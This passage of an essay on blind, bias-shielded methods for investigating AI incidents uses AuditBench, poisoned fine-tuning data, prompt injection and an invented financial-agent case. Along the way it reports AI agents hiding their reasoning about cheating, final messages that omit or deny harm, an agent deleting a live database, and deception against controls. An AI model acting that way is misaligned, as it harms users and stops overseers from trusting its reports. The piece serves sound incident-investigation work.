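With the later *AuditBench*, researchers can repeat such exercises many times. It provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, that are trained not to confess to them. Researchers give an AI investigator different sets of tools and measure which ones help it find these behaviours. It did best with tools for questioning a model from the outside, especially ones that use other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Tools for studying a model's inner workings sometimes helped. But several tools that performed well on their own did not help the investigator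 when it had to decide how to use them.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how researchers had planted a behaviour. It found a behaviour more easily when models had learned it from specially written documents than from examples of the behaviour. Training models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviour harder to find. A success rate from such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how its makers hid the behaviours, just as the Houston results depend on which guns the staff used. Faults that arise by accident in real models may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

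These exercises measure whether an investigator can find a cause, but not how often an investigator reports a cause that isn't there, because every model in them has one to find. Adding some ordinary models without identifying them would make it possible to count false alarms.

The exercises also do not show whether the context of a case misleads investigators. The four teams knew nothing about the hidden objective, but unlike many reviewers of real incidents, they also had no wrong theory to resist. A team could do very well in a blind audit and still go wrong if a confident colleague told it what to look for.

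Researchers could test this by giving a misleading briefing to half of the teams, chosen at random. All teams would receive the same model, tools, time and neutral description of the system. The misleading briefing would add a plausible but false statement, for example that engineers suspect the model of flattering its users, when the planted behaviour is something else. The researchers would then compare how many teams in each half found the real cause and how many reported the false one. They should also check how the teams spent their time, since a team might find the right cause after wasting most of its effort on the wrong one.

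Some of the extra briefings should be correct, because teams that took part more than once would learn to ignore them if they were all false. Including correct briefings would also show what investigators lose when nobody tells them a useful theory. An organisation needs to know this before it decides to withhold theories from its reviewers.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough teams. Suppose 75% of teams find the cause without the false briefing and 50% find it with the briefing. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group. Recruiting 116 skilled teams would be very expensive. Each team could instead audit several models, some with a false briefing and some without, but never the same model twice, because the team would remember the answer.

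An AI investigator that keeps no memory between audits does not have this problem. Researchers could run it on each of the 56 *AuditBench* models with and without a false briefing, for a total of 112 audits, then repeat the audits to separate the effect of the briefing from ordinary inconsistency. This would be an easy way to find out which briefings do the most harm to AI investigators, though human investigators would still need to be tested separately.

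## What has to change when the evidence is an AI model

Reviewers of an AI incident can sort their material into trace evidence, reference material and context, as forensic laboratories do, but some of the material does not fit these categories well.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a useful invented case for trying this out. A financial advice firm runs an AI agent built on another company's model. The agent can search a store of documents, read customers' histories and make transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the store, a model update, weak checks on transactions, or a prompt injection (instructions that an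 attacker hides in text the agent will read).

| Forensic category | In an AI incident | In the financial case |
|---|---|---|
| Trace evidence | Logs, outputs, tool calls | The agent's advice to clients and the record of the transaction |
| Reference material | A suspected dataset, model update or known failure type | The training examples, the corrupted document, the model before and after its update |
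| Context | Press reports, a colleague's theory, the model's own explanation | An engineer's hunch about poisoning, or the agent's answer when someone asks why it made the transaction |

### Where the mapping is disputable

The agent's own explanation is the hardest item to classify. An explanation given after the transaction belongs with context, alongside a colleague's theory, because it did not exist at the time and may depend on how the engineer worded the question. But any reasoning the agent wrote before the transaction is part of the record of the incident, so it is trace evidence.

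An agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. A reviewer could therefore read the agent's actions first and record what they show before reading the reasoning. This would be slower, because actions are often hard to follow without the reasons for them.

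A known failure type such as "reward hacking" makes poor reference material because people define it differently, whereas a suspect's fingerprint has fixed features. A reviewer asked to check a transcript for reward hacking mostly learns what the cause usually is. The category is useful for comparison only if somebody has already written down what a transcript must contain to qualify and what would rule it out.

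The same item can also belong to two categories. The corrupted document in the store is a suspected cause, so it is reference material. The text the agent retrieved is trace evidence, and it may differ from the stored document if somebody has edited the store since. An alert from an automated monitor mixes evidence with opinion, but a case manager can pass on the flagged lines without the monitor's label.

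### Separating the people who suggest causes from those who test them

Unlike a fingerprint examiner, an incident investigator often has to think of possible explanations before testing them, and context helps with this. Someone who knows about last week's update and last month's incident will think of causes that an analyst shielded from that context would miss.

Ezell and colleagues' framework covers many possible causes of an incident. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures of the agent itself, such as misunderstanding a request. The framework also links possible causes to the information needed to test them, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's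 tools.

A review team could divide the work along that line. One person would see the whole case and list the possible causes, with the observations that would count for or against each. Others would look for those observations without knowing which cause their colleagues favoured. This proposal is based on an analogy with forensic laboratories, not on trials in AI incident reviews.

The wording of a question can reveal the suspected cause to the tester. A tester who is asked "Did the agent read document 417 before it recommended the product?" knows which document is under suspicion. The team could instead ask for a list of every document the agent read in 20 conversations, half of which ended with the fraudulent recommendation. The person who wrote the list of causes can check whether document 417 appears more often in the conversations that ended that way. Testers should also note anything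 odd that nobody asked about, since the list of causes may not include the real one.

A team can divide the evidence as well as the people. Roodman's review of physicists' methods, *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes settling the method on part of the data and then applying it unchanged to the full set. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) is stricter, counting an analysis as fully blind only if researchers leave the early data out of the final result. With a thousand transcripts, reviewers could look for possible causes in 100 and test them on the other 900. A pattern that appeared in the first 100 by chance would probably not recur. Reviewers can't do this if the incident left only one transcript.

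Some causes are also hard to test one at a time. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", may together have caused the problem. OpenAI mentioned changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions of the model (2 × 2 × 2), which may be too expensive if each version needs its own training run.

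### Predicting what the model will do when it runs again

A developer can often run a model again to see what happens, which is impossible with a crime. Investigators can therefore test a theory by predicting what a rerun will show, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did in the dispute over shutdown resistance. In the financial case, removing the corrupted document should stop the bad advice if the document caused it, but not if the training examples did.

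They should write down these predictions before the test, along with the number of runs and a definition of bad advice. An investigator attached to a theory may still choose a favourable test, but will find it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

A single run proves little, because the same input can produce different behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several reasons, including randomness in text generation, changes in the document store and updates by the provider. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised transaction in 2% of runs. If removing the document made no difference, the chance of seeing no such transaction in 50 runs would still be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so 50 clean runs would be weak evidence that the document was responsible. The firm would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in that case.

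Outputs from these tests are experimental results, so reviewers should keep them separate from the incident records. Reproducing a behaviour shows that a suspected cause can produce it, but not that it did so during the incident.

### Giving neutral codes to suspect and innocent versions

If reviewers suspect a recent update, they may read the updated model's transcripts more harshly than the old model's. Physicists guard against this kind of bias with blind analysis, in which researchers cannot see the answer until they have finished analysing the data. Roodman gives the early example of Frank Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so Dunnington asked his machinist to choose one near 340° and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Until then he could not know whether his result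 agreed with anyone else's.

In a 2015 *Nature* essay, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method. According to a Stanford News interview with MacCoun (2015), a computer can add noise to the data, shift the values or scramble the labels. Researchers then choose their methods without knowing which hypothesis each choice will help.

Scrambled labels are the easiest of these to use in an incident review. A case manager could collect transcripts from the suspect version and from several versions that nobody suspects, then replace the version names with random letters. The analyst would rate the transcripts and record the ratings before learning which letter stood for which version. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that this takes at least two people, one to hide the information and one to plan the analysis. The case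 manager could also include one version twice under different letters. Any difference between its two sets of ratings would show how much ratings vary when the version is the same.

For numerical results, physicists can hide the answer itself. The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter, showed its researchers this figure:

hidden value = ±1 × true value + C

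A computer chose the sign and the constant C at random. Suppose an update raises the rate of bad advice by 3 percentage points. If the computer chooses a minus sign and sets C to 7, the analyst sees 4. The analyst then excludes some runs in which a tool crashed. This cuts the true difference to 2 points, so the displayed figure changes to 5. The analyst can tell that the exclusion changed the result by one point, but not whether it strengthened or weakened the case against the update.

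Analysts may still be able to work out which model version a coded label stands for. Roodman recounts that the BABAR collaboration could not draw its fitted curve over its data, because the curve's shape would have revealed the answer. Similarly, a transcript may reveal the version if it includes the model's name, a mention of a recent event or unusually long replies. A case manager can remove names but can do little about style. One check is to ask the analysts at the end which version they think each letter stood for. If there were four versions and analysts identified the suspect one much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding probably failed.

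Physicists disagree about whether blinding is worth the trouble. Roodman points to 14 measurements of the lifetimes of certain particles that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, Golub (2023) replies that there is surprisingly little evidence of bias in physics, and that blinding can make it harder to find errors and follow up surprises. The KTeV team had to remove the random sign early to study the experiment's errors properly.

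Golub's main example is less convincing. A team looking for a rare particle decay missed a signal that "could have been seen on the first day". By the physicist's own account, the team had focused on reducing background events because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was much rarer. The team was misled by an expectation from a previous result, which blind analysis is meant to prevent.

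The method's supporters raise a more serious objection. Golub quotes Klein and Roodman's admission that their techniques, and perhaps any blind technique, cannot work when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. Reading transcripts is similar, because nobody can hide an agent's misconduct from the person who has to spot it. But when reviewers compare versions, they are looking for a difference that no single transcript contains. Neutral codes can hide which version produced each transcript, even though the reader sees everything the agent did.

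Codes offer no protection until reviewers have a suspected cause. Roodman describes the same difficulty in searches for new particles, where physicists do not know in advance which part of the data to hide. He thinks these searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. In an incident review, codes can therefore help reviewers test causes but not think of them.

Reviewers also need a rule for what they may do after they learn the codes. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* defines full blinding as requiring researchers to accept the result without changing any step. MacCoun would allow further analysis if researchers label it "post-blind" and treat it as less credible. MacCoun's rule is better for an incident review, because a developer should not leave a known mistake in a report about a dangerous system.

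### Using fresh AI instances as blind analysts

A person cannot forget the engineers' theory after hearing it, but a developer can start a new instance of an AI analyst with no memory of the case. That instance would receive only the transcript and a neutral question. Reviewers could also give the theory to some instances and not others, as in the experiments on AI judges, to measure how strongly it affects their reading of that transcript.

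A fresh instance may still have information that could bias it. Its training data may have covered earlier incidents, and with web access it could find press reports about the current one. A folder called "deception_cases" would also reveal the theory. The case manager has to check everything the instance can access, including any notes that earlier sessions saved.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each copy gives the wrong verdict on 20% of transcripts. The table compares copies whose errors are independent with copies that all get the same 10% of transcripts wrong and make independent errors on the rest.

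| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of three copies are wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three copies are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

When errors are partly shared, a unanimous verdict is about nine times as likely to be wrong as when they are independent. Adding more copies cannot bring the majority's error rate below 10%, because all the copies fail on the same transcripts. Reviewers could use models from different developers, although these may share errors too. Testing the models on transcripts with known answers would show how often they make the same mistake. Relying on a copy of the model that failed would also be unwise, since the copy may have the same fault when it works as an analyst.

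These uses of AI analysts are proposals, and the error rates are invented to illustrate the problem. A developer would need to measure its own analysts before counting their agreement as evidence.

### Collecting evidence before it disappears

A fingerprint on a bag will usually keep until an examiner is ready, but some records of an AI system disappear almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from the most short-lived to the most stable:

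1. the working memory of the chips that run the model
2. the full text the model received for a request
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the memory of the host computer
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document store
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its own stored memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model

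They advise investigators to first collect the most short-lived evidence they can reach, however informative the stable evidence might be. Much of the evidence near the top of the list survives only if somebody set up recording before the incident.

Blinding must not delay evidence collection, so the people who collect the evidence will usually hear the first theories about the cause. A fixed checklist would reduce the influence of those theories, because the team would save the same records whatever it suspected. Preferably, someone else should interpret the transcripts later. If the collectors do it, the report should say so.

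### What reviewers can reach

Access also limits which methods a reviewer can use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels:

- **White-box access** covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. In the financial case, the model's provider has it.
- **Grey-box access** covers logs, instructions, the document store and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. The advice firm has this.
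- **Black-box access** covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator may begin with no more than this.

In the invented case, the provider traces the bad advice with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm has medium confidence in its finding about how the agent behaved in use. The regulator can show that the behaviour was systematic but cannot identify its cause, partly because the provider has since updated the model.

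Investigators with better access to a model may also hear more theories about what caused the incident. A provider's engineers can examine the weights, but they probably also know which dataset their colleagues distrust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose grading each claim in a report by the investigator's access. The report could also state what the investigator knew about the case at the time, because a white-box finding deserves less weight if the investigator had already heard the suspected cause.

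To compare model versions under neutral codes, reviewers need copies of the old versions as well as the new one. A provider can supply these, but a firm that uses the model can test old versions only if the provider still offers them. Reviewers must also be sure that they are testing the version that failed. Without a reliable record of which version that was, an outside reviewer could run a careful blind test on the wrong model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it.

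### Small teams and continuing harm

In a small company, everyone may hear about an incident within an hour. The team can still protect individual tasks from bias, for example by sending coded transcripts to someone in another department or to a fresh AI instance. Where that is impossible, the team should write down what each person knew before reading the evidence. Similarly, MacCoun would let scientists choose not to blind their research but would like them to say so.

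Continuing harm is a good reason to break the blind. Medical researchers once objected that blind analysis could endanger patients, because nobody would notice that a treatment was hurting them. MacCoun answers that a separate monitoring team can see everything and intervene while the analysts remain blind. A developer could likewise let its security staff use every available fact to stop an agent while other people work out the cause.

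A blind analyst who finds signs of continuing danger should report them at once. If the analyst then has to learn the rest of the case to help, the record should show when the analyst was told and what they were told. Anything the analyst recorded before then still counts as a blind finding.

### Reporting deadlines

Developers may have to report a serious incident long before they understand it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report, according to the New York State Senate's text. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets several deadlines for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring or lending.

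| Law | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

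These deadlines leave more room for a blind review than they seem to. The New York reporting form and the California provisions that Counsel Stack reproduces list the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither includes a root cause. New York lets developers amend their reports, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report.

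The second item on the New York form could still cause trouble. An incident is reportable if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone therefore has to form an early view of whether the model was deceiving people. In the July incident at OpenAI, it was hard to tell this from a single line of an agent's reasoning. The person who files the report should therefore not interpret the transcripts later. If the transcripts are short, a blind reader could record an initial finding before the 72 hours run out.

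Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A provider that needs to fix a dangerous system quickly should save a copy first and notify the authorities of the change.

The date when Article 73 begins to bind each provider is less clear. Its original start date was August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and those for stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so providers should check which date applies to them.

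The amendment did not delay the EU's rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Those rules require more in a report than the American forms do. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the chain of events and a root cause analysis among the contents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the EU's AI Office, so the rules already matter in practice. A developer that must explain the cause has more reason to withhold its first theory from the people who will test it.

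### Whether the rules require blinding

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a six-step workflow: establish access, identify the reachable evidence, decide what to collect first, preserve it, analyse it and report. None of the steps withholds information from an analyst. They call the workflow a first scaffold and say nobody has evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

Article 73 and the reporting section of the RAISE Act don't require blinding either. They mostly specify what a company must report and when, and leave the method of investigation to the company. Neither text prevents a developer from adding blind steps.

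## A shielded review of one AI incident, step by step

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the financial firm whose AI assistant promotes a fraudulent product can show how the separate safeguards work together. The five possible causes are poisoned fine-tuning data (extra training examples that adapt a model to a particular job), a corrupted entry in the document store, prompt injection, a model update, and weak authorisation of the transaction tool. As in the original, the actual cause is the poisoned data. All other details below are invented, including the dates, people, ratings, counts and probabilities.

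### The incident and the engineer's theory

In the invented version, the product is an investment fund. On July 1 the firm added it to the list of products its assistant could recommend. On July 6 the model's provider replaced the model with a new version. On July 9 a client complained that the assistant kept bringing up the fund, and more complaints followed. On August 3 the assistant moved $40,000 of a client's savings into the fund without asking the client. The firm switched the assistant off that afternoon and saved its records.

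Within an hour the firm's lead engineer had written to colleagues that the trouble started with the July 6 update. The engineer was wrong, though the theory was reasonable because the complaints began three days after the update. In May the provider had fine-tuned the model on 6,000 sample conversations from a contractor, and someone had slipped in 40 that praised the fund. The provider used the same conversations for the new version, so both versions had learned to favour the fund. Nobody saw the problem before July because the assistant could not yet recommend the fund.

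The firm made a compliance officer the case manager. The first analyst came from another department and had heard only that the assistant was offline. The second came from an outside consultancy and would examine the same evidence blind. A lawyer who took no part in reading the transcripts handled the reporting deadlines.

### What the first analyst may see, and when

The case manager listed each item of information and rated it from 1 to 5 on the three scales of the LSU-E worksheet, where high ratings count against early release. The ratings for the engineer's message, past incidents and the contract follow those that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for similar information in forensic work, and the other ratings are invented.

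| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the first analyst sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 conversations, without dates or version numbers | 1 | 3 | 1 | At the start |
| Record of the transaction and its automatic checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | At the start |
| List of the five causes, in alphabetical order | 3 | 2 | 1 | After writing down observations |
| Replies from the old and new versions, under neutral letters | 2 | 3 | 1 | After the initial finding |
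| Key to the letters | 4 | 1 | 1 | After rating the replies |
| Dates of the conversations, the update and the fund's launch | 4 | 2 | 2 | After the version comparison |
| The engineer's message | 4 | 3 | 5 | After the version comparison |
| Causes of past AI incidents | 4 | 3 | 3 | After the final finding |
| The assistant's own explanation of the transaction | 4 | 4 | 4 | After the final finding |
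| Contract that makes the provider pay if its update was at fault | 5 | 1 | 5 | Never |

The dates are relevant, but they come late because anyone who sees them will notice the update. The list of causes comes after the first reading so that the analyst starts from the evidence, as *Biased and Biasing* advises.

Good evidence supports holding back the assistant's own explanation. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents involving AI agents and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. The same was true of GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49 such runs.

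Their catalogue of 199 incidents also shows how past cases could mislead an analyst. Untrusted instructions, the root cause behind prompt injection, account for 41% of the catalogue, but most of those incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, only two were prompt injection. An analyst could therefore give prompt injection a starting probability of 41% or 3%, depending on which incidents seemed similar. The catalogue also leaves out any incident that takes model training to reproduce, which would exclude most cases of poisoned fine-tuning data. An analyst who therefore assigned poisoned data a probability of zero could never identify it as the true cause, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

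A case manager can also withhold too much. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got past several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later tested its reviewing system on the faulty change, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the code repositories needed for complete context. The company is now making more repositories available to its reviews. In the financial case, the first analyst therefore received the full text of every document the assistant had opened, including those unrelated to the fund.

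### The initial finding

The 60 invented conversations came from the whole period between July 1 and August 3, and the assistant had recommended the fund in half of them. The first analyst read them on August 4 and wrote down three main observations before seeing the list of causes.

- The assistant opened entry 417 in the document store, which praised the fund, in 18 of the 30 conversations where it recommended the fund and in 6 of the other 30.
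- In three conversations it opened a document containing the sentence "Present this product first", which could be a hidden instruction to the assistant or ordinary advice to the firm's human staff.
- The automatic checks approved the transaction because the client had enough money and the fund was on the approved list. They did not check whether the client had agreed.

The analyst then received the list and gave each cause a probability. Weak authorisation could explain how the transaction went through but could hardly explain weeks of bad advice, so the analyst treated the transaction as a separate question. The probabilities below concern what first made the assistant favour the fund.

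| Possible cause | Probability | Result that would raise it | Result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted retrieval entry | 30% | The bad advice stops without entry 417 | It continues without entry 417 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 25% | It stops in a copy trained without the suspect examples | It continues in that copy |
| Model update | 20% | The old version rarely recommends the fund | The old version recommends it about as often |
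| Prompt injection | 10% | More hidden instructions turn up | The bad advice continues without the suspect sentences |
| Weak tool authorisation | 5% | The logs show an outsider changing the assistant's settings | The logs are complete and show no such change |
| Something else | 10% | No test stops the bad advice | One of the tests stops it |

The last row is there because the list may be incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves add the possibility that a model working as intended did harm without any attack. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, give an example without such a row, in which an AI research tool produced a summary with false information. The analyst considered that the model had made it up, that someone had manipulated the web pages it read, or that someone had poisoned its knowledge base. The analyst used the log to rule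 out the first two and concluded that the knowledge base was the cause. This was correct in the example, but the reasoning is sound only if there are no other possible explanations.

The analyst in that example still could not tell how the poisoned text had entered the program, because the log did not record individual function calls and 1,518 of them were possible. An initial finding should therefore state what is missing from the records. In the financial case, the records did not show who had added entry 417 to the store.

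The team can also use the last two columns of the table as a plan. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) contrasts a single pass through the evidence with a search that tests several explanations and drops those the evidence contradicts.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The provider still had the old version. The case manager chose 100 messages that clients had sent in July and August, and the provider ran them through the old version once and the new version twice. The document store and product list were the same each time. The case manager removed the version names, labelled the three sets of replies K, R and T, and mixed them together. The first analyst marked every reply that pushed the fund on a client who had not asked about it.

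Wang and colleagues used a similar design to test the causes named in incident reports. They rebuilt each incident and compared it with a control that lacked only the reported cause. In 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database. The reported cause was that the agent's development work shared that database with the live site. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs of the rebuilt incident, but in none of the 15 control runs, where the agent's tests used a temporary database. This is good evidence for the reported cause.

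The invented comparison came out differently. The analyst saw the middle column only after saving the ratings.

| Letter | Version | Replies that pushed the fund |
|---|---|---|
| K | New | 19 of 100 |
| R | Old | 17 of 100 |
| T | New | 16 of 100 |

Before the test, the analyst had written that if the update was to blame, the old version should push the fund in no more than 2% of replies, about as often as it pushed similar funds. At that rate, the chance of 17 or more such replies in 100 is less than one in a billion. The chance that the update was to blame is higher than that, because the test could have gone wrong. For example, the provider might have supplied the wrong version. The analyst had put the chance of a fault like this, which would make the versions look alike, at 5%.

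The update could therefore explain the result only if the test was faulty, so the analyst multiplied its probability by 0.05. The other explanations had predicted similar results for both versions, so the analyst left their total weight at 0.80.

probability of the update = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1.2%

The other probabilities rose in proportion, to 37% for the retrieval entry and 31% for the poisoned data.

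The comparison showed that the update had not created the problem, but the update could still have made it somewhat worse. The new version pushed the fund in 17.5% of its 200 replies and the old version in 17%. With samples this small, the new version's true rate could be anywhere from about 9 points lower than the old version's to 10 points higher.

### Revealing the theory

On August 7, after the first analyst had saved the new probabilities, the case manager released the dates and the engineer's message. The analyst noticed that two of the 30 conversations in which the assistant recommended the fund took place before July 6. This was consistent with the comparison, although both could have contained ordinary recommendations. The engineer's main evidence was the timing of the complaints, which the fund's launch on July 1 explained just as well. The analyst left the probabilities unchanged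 and recorded why.

If the message had contained a new fact, such as that the provider had changed the model's standing instructions on July 6, the analyst should have raised the probability of the update and recorded the reason.

### The second analyst disagrees

The second analyst received the same 60 conversations and transaction record, followed by the list of causes. The case manager withheld the dates, the engineer's theory, the version comparison and the first analyst's finding. The second analyst gave the poisoned data 50% and the retrieval entry 10%.

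When the two exchanged findings on August 11, they found the reason. The first analyst had recorded that in 18 conversations the assistant opened entry 417 before recommending the fund. The second had also read the assistant's search terms. In 11 of those 18 conversations, the assistant had searched for the fund by name before opening the entry, so it seemed to favour the fund already. The first analyst accepted this but thought the assistant might have learned the name from notes of earlier conversations with the same clients.

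The two analysts kept both findings on record, left their probabilities unchanged, and agreed on a test that would distinguish between their two explanations. Averaging their figures or deferring to the more senior analyst would not have told them who was right. The provider searched the 6,000 fine-tuning examples for the fund's name and found the 40 that praised it. Those 40 dated from May, when the firm did not yet offer the fund. The provider then trained a new copy of the model on the remaining 5,960 examples and ran both copies with and without entry 417.

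| Training examples | Pushed the fund with entry 417 in the store | Pushed the fund with entry 417 removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 18 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Without the 40 that praised the fund | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Removing the examples nearly stopped the bad advice, while removing the retrieval entry made little difference. This fits the original scenario, in which the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. In that scenario, the provider relies on training-data attribution, a way of estimating which examples influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that these techniques are often approximate and do not prove a cause. Retraining takes longer but tests the cause directly.

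Fifteen clean runs of the retrained copy would not have been enough to show an improvement on the original copy's 18% because, by Wang and colleagues' calculation, they are still compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

Both analysts had estimated a 5% chance that this second test would mislead them, so they multiplied the weight of every explanation except the poisoned data by 0.05. The second analyst also took the version comparison into account.

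| Possible cause | First analyst, initial finding | First analyst, after comparing versions | First analyst, after retraining | Second analyst, initial finding | Second analyst, after both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 25% | 31% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Corrupted retrieval entry | 30% | 37% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Prompt injection | 10% | 12% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Model update | 20% | 1% | under 1% | 15% | under 1% |
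| Weak tool authorisation | 5% | 6% | 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Something else | 10% | 12% | 2% | 10% | 1% |

The analysts' figures started far apart, but the tests brought them close together. The final figures for the update are probably too low, because the provider supplied the models for both tests and one mistake in its records could have spoiled both.

### The release log and the conclusion

The case manager kept a log of everything the analysts received. All its entries are invented.

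| Date | Who received it | Information released | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 10:00 | First analyst | Conversations and transaction record | Observations saved at 16:10 |
| August 4, 16:30 | First analyst | List of causes | Initial finding saved at 17:45 |
| August 6, 9:00 | First analyst | 300 replies under the letters K, R and T | Ratings saved at 17:20; probabilities unchanged |
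| August 7, 9:00 | First analyst | Key to the letters | Update down from 20% to 1%; other causes up in proportion |
| August 7, 11:00 | First analyst | Dates and the engineer's message | Probabilities unchanged; two early recommendations noted |
| August 10, 9:00 | Second analyst | Conversations and transaction record | Observations saved at 15:30 |
| August 10, 15:45 | Second analyst | List of causes | Initial finding saved at 16:50 |
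| August 11, 10:00 | Both | Each other's findings | Search terms added to the first analyst's observations; probabilities unchanged |
| August 14, 14:00 | Both | Results of both tests | Poisoned data up to 90% and 97% |

With this log, an outsider can see that the first analyst had nearly ruled out the update before hearing that anyone suspected it. The log also shows what the second analyst did not know on August 10, so the firm can count that analyst's finding as independent.

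In its final report, the firm named the poisoned data as the cause of the bad advice and gave both analysts' probabilities. It added that the update might have made the problem worse, and that nobody had established who planted the 40 examples.

The report treated the transaction separately. The automatic checks ran as configured, as they had in the original scenario, but the configuration was itself the weakness because it let the assistant move a client's money without the client's agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute 21 of the 72 real-world incidents to this kind of unchecked authority. When they required a simulated user to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models they tested caused any harm. But GPT-5.6-luna then completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without this defence. The firm could limit this drop in completed tasks by requiring confirmation only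 for payments.

### The first day without shielding

Suppose the first analyst had instead begun on August 4 by opening a ticket called "Fund recommendations since July 6 update", with the engineer's message at the top. The ticket would have changed the review from the start by affecting which conversations the analyst read. Instead of receiving conversations from the whole period, the analyst would have picked 30 from after July 6, because the trouble supposedly began then, and would never have seen the two earlier recommendations.

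The analyst then reads 30 of the old version's conversations from June for comparison, and none mentions the fund. The firm did not offer the fund in June, so the assistant could not have recommended it then, whatever caused the incident. The result should therefore not change the probabilities. An analyst who overlooked the fund's launch date might think the result 20 times more likely if the update was to blame. The odds on the update would then rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or from 20% to 83%.

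By evening the firm has asked the provider to restore the old version and switched the assistant back on. The old version pushes the fund about as often as the new one, so clients go on receiving bad advice until somebody reopens the case. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same danger, that operators who blame the wrong part of a system will fix the wrong part. It cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model. An operator misled by this might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place.

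Coincidences have misled real investigators too. When the internet company Cloudflare had a large outage on November 18, 2025, its engineers first suspected a huge attack. Cloudflare (2025) later explained that the cause was an internal file that had grown too large for its software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* adds that the company's status page went offline at the same time by chance, which made an attack seem plausible. The engineers took about two and a half hours to find the file.

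Reviewers can be just as tempted to blame a recent model update. The bug that Anthropic's code reviews missed was one of three faults behind six weeks of complaints about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that all three came from changes to the product around the model and did not affect its weights.

The invented first day illustrates how a theory can influence a review, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens or how large the effect is. The engineer was wrong because the example required a wrong theory. If the update had been the cause, the unshielded analyst would have been right on the first day, and the shielded analyst would have taken three days longer.

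### Signs that a shielded review has failed

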